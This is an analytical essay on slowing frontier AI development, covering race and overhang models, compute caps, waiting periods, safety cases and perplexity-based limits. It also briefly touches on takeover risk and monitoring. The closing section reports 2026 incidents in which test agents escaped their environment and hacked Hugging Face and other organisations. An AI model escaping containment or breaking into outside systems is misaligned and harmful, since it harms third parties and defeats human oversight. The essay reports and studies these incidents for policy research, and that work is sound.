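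In one example, α is 2, β is 1 and g is one half, so the two limits are 0.5 and 1, and the effective hazard is 0.9. A company with a small lead tries pacing until its rival catches up, but the rival races throughout. The leader ends up with about 1.5 percent less than if it had raced from the start. That small loss is enough to make a company that cares only about profit keep racing. It would slow down if it expected the rival to pace after catching up.

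Hidden progress makes pacing harder to sustain. If rivals learn about a model only when its developer deploys it, a company can race secretly during the lag between building and deployment, gaining a lead of (1 − g) times the lag. With g at one half and a lag of six months, the lead would be three months of full-speed development. When the hazard is low, pacing fails however short the lag is. When the hazard is high enough, pacing can survive any lag. In the middle range, it survives only if the lag is below some limit.

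Fudenberg and Koh suggest that placing outside evaluators inside the companies could shorten this lag. According to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*, Amodei promised in September to give such evaluators permanent, employee-level access. This would help as it does in the model only if rivals learned enough from the evaluators to know whether a company was racing. A drawback of delaying releases is that companies go longer without seeing each other's progress.

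The model assumes that safety advances at the same speed whatever the companies do, which is disputed. The assumption is reasonable for respirators and for software repairs that wait on people, but doubtful for open-ended alignment research if stronger models would make that research much faster. In that case, pacing would also slow the rise of the safety threshold, and companies would have less reason to choose pacing. The model also leaves out followers' reliance on the leader's models. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might apply to the United States and China, but a follower that needs the leader's models can't race at full speed once the leader slows, so the leader would presumably lose less by slowing.

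Gan's model of three competing companies gives another reason to doubt that one company can do much alone. When one adopts the speed that would be best for all three together, the other two slow only part of the way, so the risk falls by much less than under a rule for everyone. If all of them raced, they would finish the dangerous period in 18 months, compared with 69 under such a rule. (Gan set the strength of the competition so that racing companies would put half their compute into research, so these figures illustrate the problem but don't measure it.)

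In the same model, the race ends if every company publishes its findings at once, because nobody can then get ahead. Publishing would also help the foreign rivals that American companies are trying to hinder by blocking distillation.

### How large a lead is enough?

China's government has shown little interest in slowing down on American terms. Its foreign ministry said that the calls for a slowdown came from a "Cold War playbook" and that confrontation would disrupt the global governance of AI. Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) describes distillation as a widely accepted technique that American companies now call theft and a threat to national security. Beijing has reason to be suspicious, since Amodei's September essay describes keeping the democracies' lead "as large as possible" as a key part of pacing.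 Chip controls and limits on distillation may make it safer for the United States to slow down alone, but they probably make a joint slowdown harder to negotiate.

Without an agreement, the American government would have to decide how much of its lead to give up. Trump wants to give up none of it, because he thinks "whoever wins AI, wins". In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want to extend the lead to allow more time for managing the risks, and think that no measure should systematically disadvantage more cautious companies or countries. They aren't sure that the benefits of pacing outweigh its downsides.

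Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead the United States would need before it could safely slow down, and nobody had a clear answer. Qian thinks fear of China would persist even with a larger lead, because people point to other supposed Chinese advantages. For example, China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but it lacks the advanced chips to turn that power into useful compute. Of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked on AI at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025.

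The figures in this section allow a rough answer for cybersecurity. Suppose defenders need a new model at least four months before a rival has one, about the time Project Zero's policy allows for fixing a flaw. If Chinese companies depend on following, as in the example, the United States could slow down by up to nine months and still give defenders those four months. If Chinese progress is independent, the limit falls to three months. Both limits are shorter than the extra year or two Amodei hopes for, and far shorter than the many years Lifland wants. If the new chip rule added six months to China's delay, the limits would rise to 15 and nine months. A longer slowdown would need China's agreement, or defenders who could manage with less warning.

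## Would capability research catch up after a slowdown ends?

A year's pause may delay a dangerous model by less than a year. During the pause, factories keep making chips, suppliers keep preparing training data, and researchers not covered by the pause keep looking for better methods. When it ends, the paused companies can use all of this at once. This stock of unused chips, data and methods is called an overhang, and the worry is that it would make later progress faster and less gradual.

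### The argument in 2023

The AI researcher Nora Belrose pointed out in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023) that most proposals for a pause covered the training of models but not the development of chips, which is harder to stop because computer games and scientific work use the same chips. From 2006 to 2021, the computing power a given sum could buy doubled every two and a half years. At that rate it would grow 16-fold in ten years, so if a government lifted a ten-year pause all at once, companies could immediately train far stronger models. Existing models would also improve during the pause, because cheaper computing lets a model try many answers and check its own work.

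Belrose thought a sudden jump was dangerous because alignment depends on trial and error. If each model is only a little stronger than the last, people can correct mistakes in time and use well-tested models to help align the next one. She accepted that lifting a pause gradually would make the jump smaller, but expected politics to make the end of a pause hasty or haphazard.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano wrote in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023) that a lasting, well-enforced global pause would reduce risk if it also covered the production of some kinds of chips. He was unsure about a Western pause that covered only large training runs, partly because of "faster catch-up growth in a later period with more hardware". Many later arguments don't distinguish between these two kinds of pause.

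Some people took the argument further and concluded that researchers should use up an overhang early. In *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, the AI safety company Conjecture quotes Christiano's view that if researchers had avoided reinforcement learning from human feedback, people would have underestimated AI for longer and then faced more abrupt change. Conjecture replies that nobody can clearly separate using up an overhang from discovering new capabilities, and that a little extra progress now can bring a catastrophe much closer. That is a fair reply to someone who wants to speed up today, but it doesn't show that progress after a pause would be gradual.

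### How much of a year's pause would be left?

Gan's scenario, in which a company at full speed crosses the capability range in 18 months, makes it possible to put numbers on the rebound. In Gan's equations,

speed of development = productivity of the current model × √(research compute)

Compute doubles every six months, so it quadruples in a year and research with a given model goes twice as fast. Better models speed up research too, but a company that paused passes through the same models as one that didn't, so this effect cancels out when comparing their dates. The research completed between two dates is then proportional to the difference between the values of 2^(t/12) at those dates, where t is in months. At full speed, the whole range takes

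2^(18/12) − 1 = 1.83

If the company pauses for the first 12 months and then puts half its compute into capability research, as before, it finishes in month T, where

2^(T/12) − 2^(12/12) = 1.83

This gives T = 23.2, so the 12-month pause delays the final model by only 5.2 months. Without a rebound, the model would have arrived in month 30. Gan doesn't give this date or most of those below, but they follow from the same equations.

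| Pause at the start | Development finishes | Net delay | Development time after the pause | Time in the upper half of the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Month 18.0 | None | 18.0 months | 2.9 months |
| 6 months | Month 20.4 | 2.4 months | 14.4 months | 2.5 months |
| 12 months | Month 23.2 | 5.2 months | 11.2 months | 2.1 months |
| 24 months | Month 30.5 | 12.5 months | 6.5 months | 1.4 months |
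| 36 months | Month 39.6 | 21.6 months | 3.6 months | 0.8 months |

When a pause is short, faster research afterwards cancels the largest share of the delay. A six-week halt to all capability research would delay the final model by about 15 days. That estimate doesn't apply to Anthropic's six-week delay in 2026, which covered only its main training run. Longer pauses keep a larger share of their delay but make progress more abrupt at the end, as Belrose feared.

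Pausing later also preserves more of the delay, because the company has less development left in which to catch up. A 12-month pause at the midpoint of the range, in month 15.1, delays the final model by 10.6 months, but the company then crosses the upper half of the range in a month and a half.

In Gan's scenario, even a company that never pauses covers the upper half of the range in under three months, and the rebound after a pause makes that stretch somewhat faster. Belrose, by contrast, assumed that AI would progress slowly unless a pause disturbed it.

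### Would chips and methods really accumulate?

Gan assumes that compute grows at the same rate whatever the rules are, but one reply to the overhang argument is that companies would buy fewer chips if they couldn't use them to train better models. If compute doubled only once during the 12-month pause, then went back to doubling every six months, development would finish in month 26.4, a net delay of 8.4 months. If compute didn't grow at all during the pause, the net delay would be the full 12 months.

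During a short pause, most of the growth in compute would have to come from companies spending more, rather than from better chips. At the rate Belrose cites, a dollar buys about 32 percent more computing after a year, while compute in Gan's scenario grows by 300 percent. Companies might cut back if a pause made new models less profitable, but they also need chips to serve customers, and they order chips and build data centres well in advance. A pause of a few months would therefore probably reduce purchases very little, though one lasting several years with no clear end could reduce them a lot.

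Progress in methods is harder to predict. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that better methods cut the compute needed to predict text at a given accuracy by about a factor of three each year. One estimate based on benchmark scores is about sixfold a year. Others, which track the model that reached each score with the least compute, range from 16-fold to 60-fold.

These figures differ so much partly because they measure different things. How well a model predicts text mainly reflects the first stage of training. Benchmark scores also reflect later stages, such as reinforcement learning, which have improved a great deal recently. The highest figures describe how little compute it takes to match an existing model. They include gains from distillation, but usually leave out the compute that went into the stronger model being copied. Developers may also tune low-compute models to the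 benchmarks, which makes them look more capable than they are.

The lower figures are therefore better guides to a frontier company's rebound, because it would have no stronger model to copy. The higher figures matter more for developers still trying to match the frontier during the pause.

Better methods could shorten the delay if they improve at the same rate with or without the pause. If a threefold improvement is equivalent to three times as much compute, and the full-speed schedule still takes 18 months, a 12-month pause delays the final model by 3.1 months instead of 5.2. A sixfold improvement reduces the delay to 2.3 months, and improvements of 16-fold to 60-fold reduce it to between 1.6 and 0.9 months.

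These delays are probably too short, because much of the improvement comes from the frontier companies' own research, which the pause would stop. The benefits of some methods also appear only in large training runs, so researchers limited to small experiments couldn't tell which ones would work. But DeepSeek's success with far less compute suggests that the largest companies aren't the only source of good methods. A pause that stopped only the biggest runs, while thousands of smaller experiments continued, would leave a much larger overhang than one that stopped all capability research.

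### What the rebound does to protective work

Even with a rebound, a pause gives people more time before each level of capability arrives. After a 12-month pause at the start, the company reaches the midpoint of Gan's range in month 21.1 instead of 15.1, and the end in month 23.2 instead of 18. Work that depends only on calendar time, such as stockpiling respirators, gains about five or six months.

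Work that needs the strongest models gets less time, because the company spends about 63 days in the upper half of the range, compared with 88 at full speed. Even a fairly quick software repair takes about 59 days, so defenders could barely complete one round of repairs with those models. Outside testers, who had three days with Astra, might get even less time with each model.

This gives safety researchers about six more months with lower-half models and 0.8 fewer months with upper-half ones. The exchange is worthwhile unless a month with upper-half models is at least 7.5 times as productive as a month with lower-half ones. If half of what researchers learn from weaker models later goes out of date, this threshold falls to about 3.7. There is little evidence that stronger models make safety research that much more productive, but the range includes models much stronger than any that researchers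 have studied.

Moving through the dangerous range faster after a pause can also reduce risk, because the company holds each later model for less time and so faces less state hazard. In Gan's scenario, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the probability of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points even if safety research achieves nothing. If the pause starts after month 12.8, the danger of holding the current model for a year outweighs this benefit.

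That result depends on step hazard rising no faster than speed. If monthly step hazard instead rises with the square of speed, the outcome depends on how much safety research reduces it. After the 12-month pause, the company crosses the upper half 35 to 42 percent faster than it would without the pause, so total step hazard there rises by the same percentages before counting what researchers learned. At Gan's fitted yield, five or six extra months of ordinary safety research cut the hazard by 36 to 41 percent, which more than offsets the increase. At half that yield, total step hazard in the upper half ends up 8 or 9 percent higher than without the pause.

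### Repeating the old path with less compute

The company doesn't have to rebound. After a 12-month pause, it has four times as much compute as it would have had at the same stage without one. It can therefore cut capability research's share of compute from one half to one eighth, and that research will still use as many chips at each stage as on the original schedule. Every model then arrives exactly 12 months late, and development finishes in month 30.

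This frees three eighths of the company's compute. If all of it goes to safety research, the safety share rises from 5 to 42.5 percent while customers keep their usual 45 percent. Safety research then goes about twice as fast throughout the 18 months of development. The speedup is much smaller than the 8.5-fold increase in compute because Gan assumes diminishing returns and that half of ordinary learning happens without dedicated compute.

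Gan's results suggest roughly how much avoiding the rebound lowers risk. When a company moves research compute to safety for 12 months and then repeats the old path, with safety research back at its usual 5 percent, the risk of catastrophe is 15 percent. In a similar case where the company goes back to spending half its compute on capability research, the risk is 20 percent, though part of the difference arises because that pause starts later, in month 1.5. Gan assumes a 75 percent risk for full-speed development, so in this scenario the rebound removes only a small part of the benefit.

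Preventing a rebound would take a compute cap or similar rule that continues after the pause ends, when companies will have their largest stock of spare chips and strong commercial reasons to use them. If methods had become three times as efficient during the pause, the old path would need only about 4 percent of compute instead of 12.5 percent, so a cap of one eighth would still allow a rebound. Christiano suggested in 2023 that governments might limit how fast frontier models' effective training compute grows, meaning compute adjusted for better methods. That would deal with both parts of the overhang, but regulators would need a reliable measure of how much methods had improved, and the estimates above differ by a factor of 20.

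### Why compute growth could break a lasting agreement

Growing compute can also make cheating more tempting during a pause. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) considers two countries, one six months behind the other, that agree to stop capability research for 36 months but continue safety research. The gap between their models doesn't change, but both countries keep adding chips, so the longer the pause lasts, the faster either could advance by secretly breaking the agreement.

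At the start of the pause, the trailing country would need 12 months of secret work to reach the level where the leading country stopped. One year into the pause it would need 8.6 months, and two years in it would need 5.7. The leading country would have to discover the violation and restart its own research within that time.

Gan treats this as a problem of inspection costs. In the example, each country values the agreement at 2.5 points, an open race at 1, and a secret advance that succeeds at 3.2. If inspectors catch the cheater in time, both countries go back to racing. Cheating stops being attractive once the chance of being caught in time reaches about 32 percent. If inspectors have 12 months to catch the cheater, they can reach that chance even if they take 31 months on average to discover a violation, but if they have 5.7 months, they have to work about twice as fast.

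Faster inspections lose each country more points. At the start, each loses 0.86 points, well below the 1.5 it gains by avoiding a race. By month 24 the loss is 1.8, so both would rather race than accept the inspections. The loss equals the gain at month 18.9, the last date at which the agreement can hold under these assumptions.

Halving the cost of inspections would keep the agreement possible until month 31.8, when too little of the pause would remain for the follower to catch up, while doubling the cost would rule it out from the start. If both countries also agreed to do the same safety research, and inspectors could check this, cooperation would be safer and worth more, and the last date for an agreement would move to month 25.5. Rivals that are more alike have less time to reach one. A follower with as much compute as the leader, but still six months behind, could catch up in 4.4 months,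 so no agreement would be possible at the original inspection cost.

These dates depend on values that Gan chose for illustration. With the scenario's own risks, an agreement would be possible only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Before month 6.1, a race would be so dangerous that the leader would rather keep waiting than restart in response to a violation, so its threat to restart would deter nobody. The example also treats being overtaken as a decisive loss, but in Gan's simulation a follower that cheats from the first day passes the waiting leader and still finishes second, because once ahead it has no one to copy.

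The declining catch-up time is still a problem for long agreements. The AI Futures Project's Plan A would have the United States and China pause from 2035 to 2040, far longer than any of these dates allow. The group itself warns that compute left unused under an international agreement could lead to very fast progress once the agreement ends.

Freezing the two countries' stocks of chips during the pause would address both problems. When the pause ended, the follower would still need at least 12 months to catch up, and neither country would restart with an overhang. This is close to the pause that Christiano thought would reduce risk, although he considered it unlikely without much clearer evidence of danger. Both countries would also have to give up far more than they would by halting capability research, since companies use the same chips to serve customers.

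## Can a slowdown exempt safety and defensive work?

A company can use the same chips to train a new model, to test an existing one for deception, or to help a hospital find flaws in its software. A slowdown that stopped all three would delay protective work along with the danger, so most recent proposals restrict only the work that makes models more capable.

Some proposals would limit the compute for capability research, and others would keep each new model away from capability researchers for a while. A government could also stop anything that outside assessors judge too dangerous, or companies could agree not to exceed a set level of capability. The AI Futures Project estimated the delays in this table.

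| Design | What it limits | What stays exempt | Estimated delay | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute cap of 15 percent | Compute for capability research | Serving customers, monitoring, safety research that doesn't improve capabilities | About a year | Someone has to decide what counts as capability research |
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | Use of a new model to build better ones | All other uses of the new model | About 2 months to full automation of AI research, 3.5 to 5 months to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Capability research continues with the previous model |
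| Waiting period of 14 days | The same | The same | About 2 weeks and 4 weeks | The company decides what is exempt |
| Risk ceiling or safety case | Work that assessors judge too dangerous | Work that they judge safe enough | None given | Nobody can measure the risk reliably |
| Shared capability limit | Models beyond an agreed level | Work on models below that level | None given | Companies have agreed neither a level nor a measure |

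### Capping the compute for capability research

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) of the AI Futures Project propose a compute cap, an upper limit on the share of a company's compute that goes to capability research. Companies would first disclose how they use their compute, and an independent auditor would check the figures. They would then move compute from capability research to other uses. Larsen and Dean give an example of one company before and after the change:

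| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Monitoring for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Most of the freed compute goes to customers. These include many of the defenders in earlier sections, such as security teams and vaccine laboratories that pay for access to a model. These defenders would wait longer for the next model, but the company would have far more compute to run the current one for them.

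The category that includes safety research nearly triples in the table, but with the diminishing returns in Gan's model, safety research would go only about a third faster. Most of the extra protection at each level of capability would have to come from the additional time.

Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would add about a year before an intelligence explosion, a rapid acceleration in which AI systems build ever better AI systems. Gan's equations for the speed of development give a similar delay of about nine months for the final model if capability research falls from 64 to 15 percent of compute at the start of an 18-month development period.

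The company keeps adding chips, which limits the delay. If its compute doubles every six months, as in Gan's scenario, 15 percent of its chips will provide as much compute after about 13 months as 64 percent did at the start.

A government could prevent this by capping the amount of compute instead of the share. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, suggests as one option that companies limit their spending on compute for AI research to 10 percent of their total compute spending at the end of 2026. In Gan's equations, a cap of 10 percent of a growing stock of chips delays the final model by about 12 months, while a cap fixed at 10 percent of the starting stock delays it by more than five years. These figures leave out cheaper chips and better methods, which would shorten the delay, but the two caps would still have very different effects. A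 five-year delay would also be far longer than the American lead over China.

Larsen and Dean say a year would most likely not prevent an AI takeover, and they want governments to use the time to set up a more lasting arrangement, such as an international agreement. They published the proposal quickly and aren't very confident in any particular detail.

### Making capability researchers wait

Under a waiting period, a company can finish a new model on schedule but must wait a set time before using it for capability research. Until then, the people building its successor keep working with the previous model. Safety researchers can use the new one immediately, and the company can release it to defenders and other customers.

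Safety teams would have the best model for two or three months before capability researchers could use it, which answers much of the objection that a slowdown takes away useful AI labour. The wait would also give people time to discover whether a model behaves badly before it helps to build the next one. Lifland and colleagues mention this benefit for a longer wait of about nine months, which would delay when a model could sabotage AI research or align its successor to itself.

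Amodei's version would start at 60 to 90 days, and a government agency could lengthen it substantially. Lifland estimates that the rule would delay an AI that can fully automate AI research by about two months, and one that can do nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. Both figures are medians from very wide ranges. He calls his assumptions generous because they require the rule to start in January 2027 and cover every small improvement to a model, whereas Amodei would apply it only to significantly more capable models.

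A wait delays the company by less than its full length, because research continues with the old model. Suppose a new model makes capability research 30 percent faster than the old one did. A company that waits 75 days before using it loses about 17 days of progress. If the new model doubled the speed of research, the company would lose about 38 days. Waiting periods should therefore matter more as models do more of the research, and the losses from successive models add up. This would explain why Lifland's estimate is larger for the later milestone.

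According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Anthropic is trying a 14-day version in which it won't use a new frontier model for capability research, but alignment, security and safety work are exempt. Lifland estimates that keeping this up throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the two milestones by about two and four weeks, respectively. He also values it as practice for longer waits. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic decides for itself which work counts as capability and which as safety.

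Lifland wants a longer waiting period than Amodei does, and Westover suggests six months as a stopgap, or a ban on using any model made after January 2026 for AI research. But Gan's tests of a similar rule showed that a longer wait can raise the risk if most of the delay comes when the models in use are already dangerous. Foreign rivals can also distil a new model as soon as the company releases it, so a waiting period slows the leader without stopping its followers from copying it.

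### Stopping only what looks dangerous

A safety case is a company's argument, backed by evidence, that a model will not cause harm or escape human control. If outside auditors find the argument unconvincing, the company has to stop development until it has answered their objections. A risk ceiling works similarly but sets a numerical limit, such as the AI Futures Project's 1 percent a month.

In principle, a ceiling is the most selective design. Lifland and colleagues argue that a company with a strong safety case should be allowed to advance, because people would then have more time to use capable models for safety research. A ceiling would also reward a company for choosing a safer method, even one that needed ten times as much compute. A compute cap would discourage that choice, because the method would use up the company's allowance faster.

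The delay would depend entirely on how strict the assessors were, and could range from none to a halt in development lasting years. Lifland and colleagues considered a well-run risk ceiling the best long-term arrangement, but warned in August 2026 that it would take more preparation and that an incompetent or malicious government could abuse it more easily.

By November, Westover was arguing that safety cases were the wrong way to slow AI now. His main reason is that nobody knows, even in theory, how to show convincingly that a model capable of great harm is safe. Auditors would be under heavy pressure to let development continue, and would have to rely on judgements that companies could dispute. He expects that they would approve dangerous models. They might also treat some companies more leniently for reasons unrelated to safety.

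His other main objection would apply even if the tests were perfect. A company can create danger before deploying a dangerous model, because thieves could steal its methods and use them elsewhere. Westover compares safety cases to a plan to brake only when a car is close to a cliff. Stopping may take longer than expected, and other countries may not have time to agree to stop as well.

Astra's behaviour supports the first of these objections. Apollo couldn't draw a firm conclusion from its tests of that model, so an auditor probably couldn't have judged whether its monthly risk was above or below 1 percent. Westover worries that a safety-case rule would also lead companies to avoid public releases and tests in which a model might do something bad, such as difficult hacking exercises. Researchers would then find fewer of the failures they need to study.

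But a fixed cap doesn't remove the need to assess risk. Whoever sets it must decide how strict it should be at first and when to relax it, which takes the same missing evidence. Westover accepts that risk assessment matters, and wants people to develop a science of it while simpler limits slow AI development. The disagreement with Amodei is largely about which should come first. According to Lifland, Amodei prefers blocking models to capping research compute, and would block those that reach certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety and security. Lifland agrees that the government should have the power to block a dangerous model, but expects disputes over such decisions to be unavoidable.

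### OpenAI's proposal for common limits

OpenAI's chief scientist wants companies to agree in advance on how capable their models may become before safety methods improve. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposes to base such limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model reads text in small pieces called tokens and gives each possible next token a probability. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next in a text of N tokens, then

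log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

A lower score means better predictions. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would score about 0.69.

The score was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. OpenAI saw major new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics once the score fell below 0.8. Pachocki expects more to appear between 0.68 and 0.7, but doesn't know what they will be and says OpenAI may not be testing for them.

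Pachocki wants companies to promise not to pass a common limit until they reach a definite milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to the monitors that read a model's chain of thought. They would then agree on a new limit and a new milestone. Work on models below the limit could continue, so safety researchers would have time to catch up using models at that level. He expects AI to help them, but probably not enough to match how fast it could improve the training of new models.

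That is close to pausing once models are useful and while people can still read their reasoning. The difficulty is setting the limit. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* noted that Pachocki didn't say what the first limit should be or when it should start. He also didn't say how anyone would measure the safety milestone or who would verify it, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026).

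Perplexity would also have missed most of the progress between 2023 and late 2025. Zvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. Most of the improvement came from later stages of training and from teaching models to reason before answering. Mint's *Explained* lists this among the weaknesses Pachocki himself names, along with the unknown minimum possible score. As models approach that minimum, smaller improvements in the score will mean larger jumps in ability, so a slight error in setting the limit could matter a great deal.

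Companies would also have to measure perplexity the same way. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, Davidmanheim (2026) explains that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Each token is then easier to predict, so an Anthropic model would seem closer to the limit than an equally good OpenAI one. Measuring perplexity per character instead of per token would fix this, but companies would still need to agree on which texts to test on. Pachocki proposes other measurements alongside perplexity, which would help cover what it misses.

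Eight days later, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman gave the idea a broader purpose in *People must remain in control of the future*, which they co-wrote. It calls for limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". Pachocki's limits are temporary, since companies could pass each one after reaching the milestone. A limit relative to people might be permanent, although better tools might let people control more capable AI.

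An agreement on common limits could break American competition law. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that courts could treat a pact to slow development as an agreement between competitors to restrict output, which the Sherman Act forbids. If a court decided that restricting output was the pact's only purpose, a safety justification would probably not save it. An agreement to fund safety research together, while each company chose its own speed, would be easier to defend. Existing exemptions give only partial protection, so companies would probably need government support or a new law. A compute cap or waiting period would raise the same problem if companies agreed on it among themselves, but not if a law imposed it or one company adopted it alone.

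### Which research counts as capability research?

A compute cap or waiting period can exempt safety work only if someone can tell that work apart from capability research. Three examples show why this is difficult.

- An alignment team trains a model not to exploit flaws in its tests. The model becomes more honest, but it also becomes more useful for building its successor, as often happens with safety work.
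- An AI agent improves the software that runs a company's experiments. Both the alignment team and the capability team use that software.
- A bank uses a model to repair its systems, and the company later trains a new model on records of the work. The bank's use is defensive, but it also helps to make the next model more capable.

Larsen and Dean count compute as capability compute if it has any positive effect on capabilities, even if the work also improves safety. The cap would therefore cover the alignment team's training in the first example and the agent's work in the second. In the third, Larsen and Dean would exempt the compute that served the bank, except for the part that fed into training. In their example of an unrestricted company, that part is 2 percent of all compute.

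A strict definition makes it hard for a company to present capability research as safety research, but it also leaves some safety work under the cap. An alignment team whose methods make models more useful would have to compete with capability researchers for a much smaller pool of compute. A looser definition would leave more room for that team but allow faster progress. Larsen and Dean admit they can't give a crisp definition. They think the exact line matters little as long as no exempt work inside the company greatly improves capabilities.

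Dean and Larsen (2026) describe on the proposal's own website how an outsider could check a company's compliance. The company would log every job on its chips, recording who ran it, how long it took and which model or data it used. People and AI models would then sort the jobs into capability research and other work, and convert the hours on different chips into a common unit. Every two weeks, the company might publish the totals and describe perhaps 30 exempt research projects, chosen at random but with larger projects more likely to appear. An auditor would verify the results.

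Dean and Larsen don't consider this basic method reliable enough for companies with a strong reason to mislead. They argue that additional measures could keep the error to about 6 percent even for these companies. If that means 6 percent of all compute, a company that reported using 15 percent for capability research might be using 21 percent. By Gan's equations, its final model would be about seven months late instead of nine. The cap would still achieve most of its purpose if the 6 percent estimate is right, but no frontier company has yet shown that it is.

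Nearly every other design needs similar checks. Lifland (2026) explains in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that an auditor enforcing a waiting period has to know which models are running on a company's chips and what those models are doing. Even a safety-case rule needs a way to confirm that a company has stopped when its case fails.

Gan cites research showing that outsiders can detect and count compute, and that cloud providers can see whether a customer is training a model or running one. The purpose of an experiment is much harder to check, because someone has to read the code and understand what the researchers hope to learn. Companies have been reluctant to give outsiders the access this requires. Zvi reports that, despite their promises, Anthropic and OpenAI have not given outside evaluators fully employee-like access, partly because they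 want to protect their intellectual property.

Lifland and colleagues suggest a way to avoid most of the classification. Companies would have to use at least 70 percent of their compute for serving customers and 25 percent for safety research, and publish all the code and results from that research, with limited exceptions. Auditors would check whether the company had published the work, without having to decide whether it counted as safety. A company has little reason to use the safety compute for capability research if its competitors can read the results. But foreign rivals could read them too, including any safety method that makes models more capable.

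A company that slows down alone can more easily define what to pause. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, points out that it can define the pause by its existing teams, stopping the work of some and moving their staff to alignment or products. This definition wouldn't suit other companies, but it would let one company begin before everyone had agreed on a general rule.

Under a general rule, a regulator would need a fast way to decide hard cases, as NIH had for its MERS mouse studies.

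### Paying for safety research without a slowdown

A company could also increase safety research by taking compute from customers rather than from capability research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares how much customers lose under each option for the same reduction in risk. It starts from the 18-month scenario, in which 50 percent of compute goes to capability research, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to serving customers.

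Customers lose in either case. They get less service during the 18 months if the company takes their compute, and they wait longer for better models if it takes compute from capability research. The company also finishes that research later, and Gan assumes that customers then receive all the compute the research had been using. Gan limits their total loss to 11.5 percent of the services they would have received in the 18 months, or about two months of average service.

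If the extra compute comes from customers' share and the split stays constant over time, that is enough to raise safety research from 5 to about 15 percent of compute. Customers keep about 35 percent, and every model still arrives on its original date. The company does better still by giving safety most of the extra compute early on, because early findings reduce more of the danger still to come, while customers value compute more later, when the models are better. With this timing, the risk of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 percent. If the risk at full speed is 25 percent instead, it falls to 14 percent.

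The best rule Gan tested could also slow capability research, but it was less than one percentage point better. So in this scenario, a company can get nearly all the safety available at that cost without delaying anything. This seriously challenges the case for a slowdown, at least where the aim is to fund more alignment research.

But Gan compares ways to use a fairly small sacrifice, and that comparison doesn't show that a larger one would be pointless. A year's pause would require customers to give up much more than the limit allows, because they would wait longer for every later model and for the large increase in compute they get when capability research ends.

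In the model, slowing capability research adds more in several circumstances, including when customers can't use much of the compute that the research eventually releases. Gan's main case assumes that customers' share of compute jumps from 45 to 95 percent when the research ends, so they lose a lot if it ends late. But chips that a company bought for training may not suit customers. If their share after the research ends would be below 63.5 percent, customers lose less for the same reduction in risk when the next unit of safety compute comes from capability research than when it comes from their own service.

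Allowing customers to lose more of their services has a similar effect. As the company takes more compute from customers, what they have left becomes more valuable to them, so slowing capability research becomes a smaller sacrifice by comparison. When customers can lose 34.5 percent of their services, slowing research is the smaller sacrifice however much compute customers could use afterwards.

The answer also depends on how a company already divides its compute. If capability research uses a large share, the company can take some of it away with little delay, and has less to take from customers. In Gan's model the answer changes when the research share exceeds 64 percent, which happens to be the share in Larsen and Dean's example. Gan also cites one frontier company's 2026 accounts, in which at least 73 percent of compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. Some of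 that presumably went to work other than capability research. But if these figures are typical, the scenario in which customers get 45 percent of compute understates the value of slowing down.

Slowing also helps more when safety research needs time more than chips. Extra compute does little for a team that is waiting for a long experiment to finish or for a person to check a proof, but delaying the next model gives the team more months to work. Chen's agents, which could test a method in half an hour, are closer to needing chips more than time.

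Gan also tests what happens if a government has to fix the shares before anyone knows how productive safety research is. This does little harm unless safety work also speeds up capability research. In that case, the government can't know in advance how much a given allocation will harm customers, and the classification problem returns even though nobody intended a slowdown.

These percentages rest on the same fitted safety yield as Gan's other results, so they depend on judgements about the risk. They also leave out defensive work outside the company. If the compute for alignment research comes from customers and every model still arrives on its original date, software maintainers get no more time to install fixes, nor do governments to stockpile respirators. Some defenders would lose compute, because they are among those customers. Larsen and Dean's cap is better for defenders outside the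 company, because it moves compute to customers and also delays the next model.

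## What did the pauses of 2026 do to safety work and to capabilities?

OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped parts of their research more than once in 2026. These pauses are the nearest thing to direct evidence about an AI slowdown, but they were short, and nearly all the information about them comes from the companies.

Most of the 2026 pauses followed an incident in July. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack when its agents got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI reported that a model had combined stolen credentials with previously unknown software flaws to find a way to run code on Hugging Face's servers. METR found in an August investigation that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the models involved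 were GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, which was mainly responsible. OpenAI says the models were trying to complete cybersecurity tests, including ExploitGym.

KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists similar cases that other companies then disclosed. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations. Meta and Google also admitted that their models had broken into outside companies during tests.

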